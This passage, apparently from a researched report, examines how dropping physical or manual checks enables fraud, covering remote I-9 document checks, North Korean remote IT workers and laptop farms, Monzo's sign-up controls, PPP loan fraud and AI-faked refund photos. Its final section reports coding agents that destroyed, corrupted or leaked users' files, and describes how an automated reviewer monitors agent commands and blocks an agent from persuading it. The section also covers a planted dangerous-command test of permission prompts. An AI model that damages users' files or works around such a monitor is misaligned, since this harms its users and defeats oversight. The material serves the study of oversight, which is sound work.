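| Laptop handed over | The right person has it, in a known place | A parcel sent to an address the newcomer supplies |
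| Work at a desk | The person hired does the work | A login from the right account |

The parcel has the same weakness as Instagram's password reset link, because it goes wherever the person asking wants it to go.

### Checking documents by live video

A 1986 US law requires employers to verify that everyone they hire may work in the country, and employers record this on Form I-9. Regulations required the employer, or someone acting for it, to physically examine the employee's documents within three business days of the first day of work.

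The government relaxed the requirement in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) introduced a lasting alternative on August 1, 2023. Under DHS's *Optional Alternative 1 to the Physical Document Examination* (2023), the employee sends copies of the documents, front and back, and then shows the same documents in a live video call. The employer marks a box on the form to record that it used the procedure, and keeps the copies in case of an audit. The procedure is open only to employers in good standing with E-Verify, a government service that compares the details on the form with official records.

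The main argument for the change was cost. Employers told DHS that they had been flying new hires to the nearest office, sending personnel staff long distances, or paying stand-ins near the employee's home to look at the documents. DHS's accompanying rule, *Optional Alternatives to the Physical Document Examination* (2023), cites one employer's estimate that 54% of the stand-ins it had used since May 2022 had filled in their part of the form incorrectly.

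Opponents warned that counterfeits would pass more easily on a screen, and one pointed out that people who work from home can still visit the office once. DHS conceded that someone holding a card can feel its material and see its holograms and tiny printing more clearly, and that a remote examination alone "does not provide this level of detailed inspection". It argued that E-Verify, training in spotting fraud and the stored copies made up for the loss, but admitted that it had no data comparing fraud or error in remote and in-person checks and could not tell whether either had changed during the pandemic.

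DHS was still more careful than most organizations that drop a physical step, because it identified what handling a document contributes and required another safeguard in its place. But E-Verify mainly confirms that an identity is real and that its owner may work, so a stolen American identity passes both checks. When an employee shows a passport, E-Verify sends the employer the official photograph to compare. For a driver's license, DHS describes only a check of the details, so a forged license with a real person's details and the impostor's face would probably pass.

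The deadline matters too. An employer who opens a new hire's accounts on Monday morning has until Thursday to look at the documents.

The video procedure was still in force in 2026, and the penalties for misusing it had grown. According to Morgan Lewis' *ICE Rewrites the Rules on Form I-9 Violations* (2026), guidance issued that March allows employers to be fined immediately if they forget to mark the box or use video without being active E-Verify participants. Neither offense depends on whether the employee's documents were genuine.

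### North Korean remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of its workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, and its government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of what they bring in, according to the FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 13, 2026). The money helps pay for nuclear weapons. The workers often do the job they were hired for, but the FBI says they almost always take data as well, since most have to record their screens as proof of a day's work.

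Most of the early warnings about North Korean remote workers concerned software jobs at American technology companies. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025) found that they were also targeting finance, healthcare, public administration and professional services, in a growing number of countries. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) lists their methods as false identities, proxies and laptop farms. A laptop farm is a home where somebody keeps company laptops switched on and connected, so that a worker abroad can operate them and appear to be in the right country.

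These methods get around each of the steps in the table. Document checks are the easiest to defeat, because a photograph is easy to reuse. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes two employees of one company who supplied photographs of their Chinese identity cards during onboarding. Their passports had been issued a day apart, and both claimed to live on the same street. The photographs showed identical damage on the backs of the cards, because they were pictures of one card. In person, each employee would have had to show a physical card. But a clerk who saw the two cards in different weeks might not have noticed the matching damage, whereas investigators from the security firm Huntress could compare the stored photographs later.

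In April 2026, two New Jersey men were sentenced to prison for their part in a scheme that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote IT jobs at more than 100 companies. Kejia Wang received nine years and Zhenxing Wang seven years and eight months. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who together kept hundreds of the companies' computers in their homes, an arrangement known as a laptop farm, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. An overseas worker used one of the jobs to copy export-controlled technical data from a California defense contractor.

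The person who attends a remote interview needs good English but need not be the one who does the work. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes how a researcher talked their way into one North Korean group's Slack workspaces and watched a new recruit's first three weeks. The recruit had no technical skills and had never done an interview. Within days the group gave her a false identity and had her meet a client's chief executive. She was a "caller", who attends interviews and client meetings while others write the code. Comparing the face at the interview with the face on the first day would not expose this arrangement, because the same caller can appear at both. In an office, colleagues would soon have noticed that she could not do the work.

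### What a physical step costs an impostor

The FBI advises that employers can "raise friction" for the workers by using E-Verify or by requiring a US passport, several forms of identification or live verification. But it also says the workers pay Americans to get past physical steps by appearing on camera, taking part in interviews, shipping packages, taking urine tests and giving fingerprints. Some of the workers look specifically for people with money troubles, who are less likely to ask questions.

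Remote hiring fraud is not entirely new. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by three men who had lent their identities to overseas workers between 2019 and 2022. Two of them had taken drug tests in the workers' place. One of the three, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the others received at least $4,500 and $3,450. These payments total less than 5% of the $1.28 million in salaries that the scheme collected. The Wangs and four other Americans received more, nearly $700,000 in total, from a scheme that made more than $5 million for North Korea.

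These sums show why a physical step does not end the fraud. Here the value of a success, *V* in the earlier formula, is a salary that the worker may collect for months or years. The Justice Department says that individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year, so paying somebody a few thousand dollars to give fingerprints is a tolerable expense.

A physical step does more to limit the number of attempts. A group can invent applicants at a desk in Asia, but each fingerprint appointment needs someone in the right country who is willing to commit a crime. The appointment also brings part of the scheme within reach of the police. The Wangs are in prison, while eight people charged in the same case remain at large. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced operations across 16 states that seized about 200 computers. The FBI says the workers have since spread their laptops over more and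 smaller farms, so that they lose fewer in one raid. It also attributes their growing use of paid helpers partly to better detection by companies. That suggests the checks work, at least by making the fraud more expensive.

### How far the applicants get

The security company Material Security tried to measure how many suspected North Korean applicants get through hiring. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports how many false identities, or personas, the company counted over one year in the hiring processes of the organizations it monitors.

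| Stage | Personas | Share of all personas |
|---|---|---|
| Made contact | 2,429 | 100% |
| Reached an interview or later | 1,100 | 45% |
| Reached onboarding | 27 | 1.1% |

The figures include no reasons for the drop-outs, so the last row does not prove that hiring checks stop 99% of impostors. Some companies may have spotted a forgery, but others may have hired a better candidate, cancelled the job, or still been deciding when the year ended. Most honest applicants for a remote engineering job don't get it either. If one in 90 of them reaches onboarding, the process kept impostors out only by having more applicants than jobs. Material Security would need the success rate of honest applicants at the same companies to tell these explanations apart.

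The count leaves out any persona good enough to escape suspicion, so the true number of successes may be higher. But Material Security counts offer letters and background checks as onboarding, along with equipment requests and first-day IT setup, so some of the 27 may never have received an account.

Applicants also lose little from a rejection, because a group that applies to many companies can tolerate a very low success rate. Material Security saw 41% of the personas at more than one organization and one of them at 19. Of the 27 that reached onboarding, 18 were pursuing jobs elsewhere at the same time. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* links at least 22 invented people to applications at more than 1,100 companies, an average of about 50 each.

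How much a successful applicant gains depends on which files the company lets a new account open. Material Security counted the sensitive files at four organizations where a persona had reached onboarding within the previous 30 days. One held about 15 million files of source code and 130,000 with bank details, and shared almost none of them beyond their owners. Another held around 400,000 files containing Social Security numbers and 345,000 with bank details. Any employee, including a new hire, or anyone with a link could open 68% of the former and 71% of the latter. A third left about 1,900 source-code files readable by anyone who had the web address. The fourth, the smallest, had shared 21% of its financial files beyond their owners.

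These two extremes had the same hiring problem, but a fake employee could have done far more harm at one than at the other. Limiting a new account to the access the job requires protects a company even when every identity check fails, and an honest new employee only has to request more access occasionally.

### AI on both sides of the interview

Fraudulent applicants already use AI. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one who applied to Nisos, a company that investigates this kind of fraud. In June 2025 a supposed AI architect from Florida sent a résumé that repeated the job posting almost word for word and listed experience with tools from before the tools existed. In the interviews the candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. The interviewers then asked how a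 nonexistent hurricane had affected the candidate's home, and the candidate reported minor rain and wind.

Nisos went along with the application and mailed a specially prepared laptop to the address the candidate gave. That address matched neither the résumé nor the home of the real Floridian whose identity the candidate was using. Through the laptop's camera, staff saw a closet stacked with machines. About 40 devices were on the network, roughly half of them in use.

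None of these investigations attributes a fraudulent hire to the employer's own AI, so the effects of automating the employer's side have to be inferred. A program that ranks résumés by how closely they match the posting would probably have put the Florida candidate near the top. If an AI interviewer scored transcripts, those transcripts would have contained fluent answers and no record of the moving eyes. If the interviewer is available at any hour and asks everyone similar questions, a group with 22 invented applicants can also use the first few to learn the questions for the rest.

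Automation could also help employers catch fraudulent applicants. Software can check every résumé for claims to have used a tool before it was released, which few recruiters have time to do. An AI interviewer could ask every candidate about a made-up event in the place where they claim to live, although this would stop working once applicants expected it. But a company that automates hiring only to process applications faster would have no reason to add these checks.

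Automatic account creation carries a clearer risk. If software opens a new hire's email, file storage and code repositories as soon as the signed offer arrives, the worker can start copying files before anyone has checked their identity. Delays in IT departments used to leave some time for a failed background check to come back. Material Security advises employers to catch false identities before issuing any credentials. An automated system can do that by waiting for the identity check to finish, though a company that wants everything ready for the first morning may see the wait as a fault.

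### Layered checks and false alarms

The FBI believes no single sign reliably identifies these workers. It recommends "identity in depth", which combines several weak signals and continues the checks throughout employment. The signals include remote-control software on a work laptop, frequent changes of bank account or address, and programs unrelated to the job. Because each has innocent explanations, the FBI wants personnel, security, IT and management to share what they notice.

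It also warns that aggressive checks carry "unusually high risks" of false positives, which could harm honest employees and shut out qualified applicants. In an invented example, 20 of a company's 10,000 applicants are impostors, and a warning sign appears in 90% of impostors and 2% of honest applicants. The sign flags 18 impostors and about 200 honest applicants, so if the company rejected everyone flagged, about 11 of every 12 people it rejected would be honest. If it also required a second, unrelated sign with the same rates, about 16 impostors and only four honest applicants would remain flagged. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real signs overlap more. For example, an honest person who travels a lot may both log in from odd places and work odd hours.

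Huntress investigated three employees who claimed to be Chinese after an Australian partner became suspicious of them. Six months of logs showed all three connecting through services that hide a user's location, which proves nothing alone. Fewer than half of their actions fell within expected working hours. Activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang, but also 9 a.m. in Seoul and 8 a.m. in Beijing, so the hours were not conclusive either. Forged documents made the case much stronger.

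Lists of banned names work badly because many of the names belong to people whose identities the workers have stolen, so rejecting them punishes the victims. A company also can't demand more only from applicants who seem foreign. DHS reminds employers that it is illegal to ask for particular documents because of someone's nationality, so the FBI's suggestion of requiring a passport is difficult to apply selectively. A company can legally examine every new employee's documents in person, including those of remote employees.

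### Monzo's fast sign-up

Banks have changed in the same way, and a British case shows in unusual detail how one of them decided which checks to drop. Monzo has no branches, and customers join through a phone app. It grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, fined it £21.1 million for inadequate defenses against financial crime. The FCA said this was the tenth such fine on a bank in four years. Sign-up involved no AI agent, only ordinary software and staff under pressure to keep it quick.

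According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo kept its checks to a minimum so that customers could join with little "friction". Applicants sent a video selfie, their date of birth and a photo of an official identity document. At first Monzo also compared their name, date of birth and address with credit agency records, but in early 2019 it stopped requiring applicants to pass this check because it had concluded that the result did not reliably indicate criminal intent. About 20% of existing customers had failed the check.

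Monzo had a point, since refusing everyone who failed the address check would have turned away a fifth of its customers, most of them presumably honest. But among the customers it then considered higher risk, 47% had failed. A failed check was therefore a useful warning that justified asking another question, even if it did not justify a refusal.

The address check was also Monzo's main means of enforcing its rule that customers must live in the United Kingdom. Monzo removed it after judging it only on whether it identified criminals, and then could not tell whether customers met the rule. Its software accepted any British postcode, and customers gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. Some applied with a British address and soon afterward ordered a replacement card to a foreign address.

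Dropping the address check did not breach official guidance at the time. Monzo advertised that it did not verify addresses, and it let people use their accounts before their card arrived in the mail. Mailing a card is an unintended control, because someone has to be at the address to receive it. By mid-2020, Monzo feared that the missing address check had affected how many people joined to commit crime, and it brought the check back that July.

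Monzo was also slow to add a fraud check that required nothing from customers and would not have slowed sign-up. CIFAS is a British service through which banks and other firms share records of suspected fraud. In August 2018 Monzo compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with the CIFAS database, and 8.72%, or about 6,000 people, matched. CIFAS regarded that as a high rate. Monzo's board did not approve membership until March 2020, and the check went live in July. By January 2021 the bank had found about 53,600 customers who failed it, and it planned to close more than half of those accounts. Most of these customers had joined after the 2018 test, so the delay made the problem much larger.

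The FCA does not object to quick sign-up in itself, and has praised digital banks for using technology to verify customers quickly. Monzo also had a reasonable justification. An early internal review had concluded that how people used their accounts revealed more than anything the bank could ask at the start, so it would admit them quickly and monitor their transactions. The FBI's advice to keep checking employees after hiring them relies on much the same idea.

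Monzo's monitoring worked poorly, partly because the bank had not asked customers what they did for a living or what the account was for. Staff who saw a large payment had little to compare it with, and in the first half of 2019 they marked 45% of alerts as "undecided". An outside expert reviewed 30 cases that Monzo had not taken further and disagreed with the outcome in 14. Likewise, an employer who wants to spot odd working hours or locations has to establish at the start which hours and location to expect.

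The FCA does not estimate how much crime passed through the accounts. It cites outside data showing that Monzo's share of reported fraudulent payments was larger than its share of British current accounts, which fits the criticism but does not prove that the sign-up process was the cause. The scale is clearer from Monzo's later review of 217,000 customers who showed signs of risk, which it finished in early 2022. It closed the accounts of 44,163 of them, just under 1% of all its customers.

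From August 2020 Monzo was formally banned from accepting high-risk customers while it repaired its controls. By June 2022 it had opened 26,325 accounts for such customers because of technical flaws and human error. For example, its software did not apply the new rules to applications already in progress, and it accepted applications from phones that at least two other customers had used. A law firm that Monzo asked to investigate found that some key employees had not known about the ban.

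## Automatic approval of loans, payments and refunds

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), the US government's main loan program for small businesses during the pandemic, lent nearly $800 billion between April 2020 and May 2021. The first $349 billion went out in 13 days, according to the American Bankers Association's *PPP Background*. Monzo was fined over its quick sign-up, but companies that approved PPP applicants too quickly earned billions of dollars in fees. The program is the best-measured case of fast approval because the government published details of more than 11 million loans. It predates AI agents, so lenders used ordinary software, along with staff and contractors who worked under pressure to hurry.

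### A fee for every approval

Congress created the program to help small firms keep paying their workers. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, ran it. Private lenders handled the applications, and the government forgave the loans of firms that met its conditions. The size of a loan depended on payroll. Someone who worked alone and claimed to earn $100,000 a year could borrow $20,833, or two and a half months' pay.

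Lenders in the Small Business Administration's ordinary programs examine whether a business can repay. The Paycheck Protection Program required much less, according to a December 2022 report by the Democratic staff of the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. A lender had to confirm that it had received the borrower's signed assurances and some evidence of a payroll around February 15, 2020, and to check the payroll figure behind the loan. Banking rules also required it to verify the borrower's identity.

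The government guaranteed every loan in full, so a lender lost nothing if a borrower had invented the business. The government also paid lenders a fee of 5% on loans of up to $350,000 and smaller percentages on larger ones. In December 2020 a new law raised the fee on loans of $50,000 or less to half the loan or $2,500, whichever was smaller.

| Size of loan | Fee in 2020 | Fee after the change |
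|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $250 | $2,500 |
| $20,833 | $1,042 | $2,500 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Suppose 1,000 people apply for $20,833 each, and 100 of them have made up their businesses. A bank lending its own money would lose about $2.1 million by approving everyone, so it would have good reason to pay for a check that caught those 100. A PPP lender in 2021 would earn $2.5 million in fees by approving everyone. A perfect check would cut those fees by $250,000, and the lender would also have to pay for the check.

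Lenders still had some reason to be careful, because they could not be sure that the government would never pursue them. In an email obtained by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the chief executive of Celtic Bank urged lenders to lobby for the SBA to bear fraud losses. But *The Promise and Peril of Fintech Companies in Small Business Lending Programs*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that an insider at one online lender told the group that the company did not have "much incentive to do oversight". *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the Texas McCombs business school, whose researchers studied the program, puts the total fees at $38 billion.

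### Four signs of a false application

In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023), Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan searched the published loans for signs of false information and compared banks with fintechs, which are companies that lend, or process loans for other lenders, mainly online. Griffin explained the study's four main indicators to a House subcommittee in 2022 (*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*).

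Corporations and limited liability companies have to register with a state, so the researchers flagged those that were missing from the registers. They also flagged homes that had received several loans. Each loan was a fixed multiple of payroll, so they could calculate the pay per employee and flag borrowers whose pay was far above the average for their industry and area. They also looked at borrowers who had applied to another relief program, which gave applicants different reasons to exaggerate. Many had claimed ten employees in that program but only themselves in the PPP.

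At least one indicator appeared on 1.41 million loans, worth $64.2 billion. The table combines the published shares. The 7% for other lenders is calculated from the remaining figures.

| | Share of all loans | Share of flagged loans | Loans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fintechs | 32.5% | 60.9% | 23% |
| Other lenders | 67.5% | 39.1% | about 7% |
| All lenders | 100% | 100% | 12.3% |

Some of the patterns are hard to explain innocently. For example, the researchers found 938 loans to crop farmers in downtown Chicago, each for $20,000.

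Griffin and colleagues also found that suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the program, and Griffin put the rate in the last month at 25%. Over the same period, fintechs' share of the loans rose from less than 5% to more than 80%. The growth in suspicious lending weakens the most common defense of the program, that the government had to get money out in an emergency and accepted some fraud to do so, because by 2021 lenders had had a year to improve their checks.

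### Flagged loans and proven fraud

Griffin told Congress that an indicator makes a loan suspicious but does not prove fraud. The courts have not settled whether the flagged loans were fraudulent. When he testified, prosecutors had brought charges over fewer than one in 10,000 of them, and the government was forgiving more than 90%.

The most detailed criticism is Dominitz (2022), *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP*, which analyzes an earlier draft. Blueacorn, a fintech that processed many of the suspicious loans, paid for the work. Dominitz argues that the indicators disproportionately flag one-person businesses run from home. Of the businesses that borrowed through Blueacorn, 99.8% reported a single job and more than 90% gave a home address, compared with about 35% and 42% for traditional lenders. Several self-employed drivers who share a house could trigger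 the address indicator without any of them lying.

He also notes that from March 3, 2021, a rule change let sole proprietors base a loan on their gross income instead of their profit. A hairdresser with high income and high expenses could then honestly report what looks like very high pay. Nearly all of Blueacorn's loans came after that date, so the change may account for part of the rise in 2021.

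These objections are reasonable, but they don't remove the gap between fintechs and banks. Griffin's team found higher rates at fintechs for every type of borrower, even after controlling for loan characteristics. The registration indicator applies only to companies, so it cannot wrongly flag self-employed people. Flagged borrowers were also more likely to have a felony record, which would be surprising if the flags were mostly noise.

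Another complaint, from Capital Plus, a lender that worked with Blueacorn, was that the researchers had counted loans it never made, according to Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found to Be Much More Likely to OK Suspicious PPP Loans*. The complaint had merit, because the SBA later deleted almost 300,000 loans from its records, about 40% of them from Blueacorn's lenders. The researchers evidently fixed the problem before publication, because the published analysis covers 11.5 million loans, which matches the corrected records.

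Dominitz is right that nobody knows how many flagged loans were honest or how many fraudulent ones the indicators missed. They may have missed many, since the SBA's inspector general estimated in 2023 that there was more than $200 billion of fraud across the PPP and a companion program. The comparison between lenders is therefore more reliable than any estimate of total fraud.

### Checks that nobody was paid to make

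The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis obtained internal records from several fintechs. In its report, the subcommittee blames the Trump administration at length, but the figures on staff and spending come from the companies.

Kabbage, an online lender in Atlanta, had 84 employees in the teams mainly responsible for fraud reviews in April 2020. By June it had 42, even though it paid out about $1.5 billion in PPP loans that month. It passed work to temporary contractors. When an analyst asked about several applications from one device, a risk manager replied that "the risk here is not ours" but the SBA's.

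Kabbage's software let through a fraud ring's forged tax forms, all for the same amount, and the banks that received the money caught the fraud. The company also lent to an orange grove in Minnesota and to a cattle ranch whose address was a beachfront house in New Jersey, which a loan officer who knew the area might have questioned. A database search could not verify a supposed strawberry farm's name, address, phone or tax number, yet the file listed the application as "Verified".

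Warnings from outsiders and holds on payments do not help if the lender has nobody to act on them. In July 2020 a Citibank executive told Kabbage that one of its loans had gone to someone who owned no business, and offered to return the part of the money that Citibank still held. In September the executive complained to Kabbage that nobody had answered.

Blueacorn's spending shows how little the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) rewarded checking applications. A group of entrepreneurs founded the company in April 2020 solely to process PPP loans. In 2021 it approved 739,282 of 1.7 million applications and earned $1.08 billion. It spent $8.7 million on preventing fraud, which was 0.79% of that income and about $5 per application, and another $13.7 million on verifying eligibility. A marketing firm run by two of its senior figures received $666 million.

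Blueacorn had people review applications, but former reviewers, speaking anonymously, said they were ordered to spend less than 30 seconds on each one and pressured to flag fewer. The company's written guide included an applicant named Ronald McDonald among its examples of fraud to report. Under the guide, reviewers had to accept a document if they had doubts but were not certain, and had to overlook missing watermarks and odd lettering on identity documents.

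Blueacorn replied that ordinary reviewers could recognize only the crudest forgeries, and that it left the rest to specialists. This would have been sensible if the specialists had examined a sample of all applications, but they saw only those that reviewers or other sources had already flagged. They therefore usually did not see a forgery that a reviewer had accepted.

Each party also relied on someone else to check the loans. The lenders that hired Blueacorn told the investigators they had largely left fraud prevention to the company. A former supervisor said Blueacorn's managers expected the SBA to deal with whatever the company missed. The SBA, in turn, accepted the applicants' own assurances.

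Police in Florida recorded gang members recommending to each other Blueacorn and Womply, another processor. A man who later received 17 years in prison told an accomplice to apply through the online lender Bluevine because "it's all automated", and reported that four of his seven applications from the night before had gone through. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of success was more than half, a success was worth thousands of dollars, and an attempt took a few minutes of typing.

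### Automated lenders with few suspicious loans

Some lenders processed applications quickly with less apparent fraud. Square, which handles card payments for shops, and Intuit, which makes accounting software, had among the lowest rates of flagged loans. Griffin attributes this to their established procedures, reputations and many existing customers. A company that has handled a café's card payments for three years has good evidence that the café exists, and can approve a loan in minutes without asking the owner for anything.

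The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* places more of the blame on the program's design, because the guarantee removed lenders' reason to examine the risks. The guarantee surely mattered, as the messages inside Kabbage show. But Square, Intuit and the banks had the same guarantee, so it cannot explain why their loans looked much less suspicious. With the guarantee in place, how careful each lender was depended on things the program did not control, such as how much the lender already knew about the applicant and whether anybody was pressing it to check.

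Fraud rings favored Bluevine in the spring of 2020, but it tightened its checks under pressure from Celtic Bank, which funded many of its loans and had to answer to federal regulators. Celtic tracked the frauds and met Bluevine's staff daily at first, then three times a week. By June, Bluevine had added new software and more manual reviews, and the number of frauds began to fall. The two companies also tested the new checks on applications they had already approved and found that the checks would have caught 78% of the known frauds.

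By April 2021 Celtic estimated that fraud had dropped from 8.54% of the money in borrowers' first loans to 0.08% in second loans. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because anyone asking for a second loan had already been through the process once, and investigators had had less time to discover fraud in the newer loans. The 78% is better evidence, but it covers only detected fraud, and the companies did not report how many honest applicants the new checks would have refused.

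Regulation alone was not enough. Cross River, Bluevine's other partner, was also a regulated bank but took a less active part than Celtic. Nearly 20% of Cross River's loans had a suspicious indicator, compared with about 10% of Celtic's.

### Who the old process kept out

Going back to having people read every application would have been a mistake. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied which businesses got PPP loans, estimating the owners' race from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of fintech loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% of loans from small banks. Up to February 2021, when the data end, fintechs made 17.4% of all PPP loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned businesses.

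Those figures could mean that Black owners preferred to apply online. To test this, Howell and colleagues used about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, a marketplace that sent them to banks and fintechs almost at random rather than letting applicants choose the lender. At fintechs, Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get the loan. At conventional lenders they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get it, and if their application went to one of those lenders, they were 5.8 points more likely to end up without a PPP loan from any lender.

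The researchers also followed small banks that handed loan processing to a software company partway through the program. These banks' share of loans to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not, from a starting level of 4.4%. This is the study's most convincing evidence because it compares the same banks before and after the switch.

Howell and colleagues give three reasons. Software made small loans cheap enough to be worth processing, and Black-owned firms tend to be smaller. Online lenders didn't need a branch nearby. Employees also no longer chose whose application to deal with first, which left less room for prejudice. Supporting the last reason, they found that automation helped Black-owned businesses most in places with more anti-Black prejudice, measured partly through racist Google searches. Erel and Liebersohn likewise found in *Does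 FinTech Substitute for Banks?* (2020) that people used fintechs more in areas with fewer bank branches and lower incomes.

One of the study's five authors works for Ocrolus, which analyzes documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. The results also may not carry over to ordinary credit, where some applicants are riskier than others. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that differences in financial risk explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. PPP lenders carried no such risk, so they had no financial reason for the gap.

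The cost of processing loans by hand probably partly explains both groups of findings. When a small loan took nearly as much work as a large one, banks made few small loans. That kept out many honest businesses and limited how many small frauds anyone could attempt, until automation removed the obstacle.

The two effects can be separated, because checks could have caught many of the false applications without relying on a loan officer's opinion of the applicant. Griffin's team worked from public records, and the SBA later flagged nearly 800,000 loans because the business apparently did not exist in time to qualify. A lender could have looked up a company's registration before paying out the loan, and asked for more evidence if it was missing. This check would apply equally to every owner, and most honest borrowers would never have noticed it.

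### Refunds for fruit that had not rotted

Some online shopping platforms in China allow "refund only" claims, which let buyers get their money back without returning the goods. The rule saves buyers trouble, and spoiled food isn't worth sending back. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes how buyers now support such claims with AI-made photographs of damage. A court in Hunan province convicted a man of fraud for faking pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He claimed refunds on more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan (a little more than $2,000), and sold the fruit, which was in good condition.

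Returning goods was tiresome, but it left a dishonest buyer with nothing to sell. After platforms dropped that step, they relied on the buyer's photograph. This was an unintended control, because the easiest way to get a picture of a rotten durian was to have one. Image generators then made it easy to produce such a picture without the fruit, so this protection disappeared too, without any further change in the platforms' rules.

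A clothing seller named 李苒 agreed to refund a buyer for a garment that did not fit if the buyer cut it up. In the photograph, the cuts were suspiciously regular and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. The buyer backed down when the seller pointed this out, but applied again the next day and asked the platform to step in. The platform paid the refund over the seller's objection. Sellers who want to block such a buyer have to submit evidence and wait for a review, and the buyer can keep ordering in the meantime.

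肖 does not establish whether software or a person decided that claim. 王佳琳, a lawyer quoted in the article, says that sellers who appeal often meet scripted customer service and mechanical reviews. She adds that platforms compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy information that would help a seller prove that a picture is fake. Like a PPP lender, the platform makes the decision while somebody else bears the loss.

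吴沈括, a law professor, suggests letting software handle small, ordinary claims and sending large orders, new accounts and frequent claimants to a person, who would compare the seller's packing video, the original pictures and the delivery records. In the durian case, the refunds averaged about 160 yuan, so a limit based on size alone would have missed them. A rule about frequency would have caught them if the man used one account or the platform could tell that several accounts were his.

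Documented cases of an AI agent paying a false invoice or insurance claim are much harder to find, so any lesson for those payments is an inference from loans and refunds. The most practical lesson is that paying a supplier for every claim its software settles gives the supplier the same incentives as a PPP lender, unless the contract also makes the supplier bear part of the loss on false claims.

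## Human approval of what AI agents do

Blueacorn's reviewers let forgeries through partly because their managers rushed them. Programmers who supervise AI agents set their own pace, yet they also approve nearly everything they review. Their approval is meant as a safeguard, but it takes a lot of time, and the best measurements so far suggest that software can do most of this checking better.

### Why programmers turn off permission prompts

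A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and tests software. It edits files and runs commands on its user's computer with the user's permissions, so a mistaken command can erase a disk or send passwords to a stranger. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the user a potentially harmful command and lets them allow or refuse it before it runs. One long task can produce hundreds of these prompts.

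According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of a problem, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval. But many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt switched off. Half of the people who ran the agent from a command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can do almost anything.

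Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approving agents' actions and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said that permission prompts defeat the purpose of a fast assistant "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could pick more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. This is *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones.

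People who do read a prompt may still learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. A few reports fell into both groups. Prompts show the command and not its effects, so an ordinary build command looks the same whether or not a component of the program contains malicious code. People chose to publish these complaints, so the reports show how review fails but not how often.

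### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, is an automated reviewer. Low-risk steps, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, and a separate AI model judges the rest. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve something. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each step, which limits how often the agent can retry.

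To compare the reviewer with people, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. This is a planted test, a harmless imitation of an attack that shows whether a step would stop a real one.

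The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

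Anthropic also reported that the reviewer stopped 800 commands the person had approved, and that the person stopped six the reviewer had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

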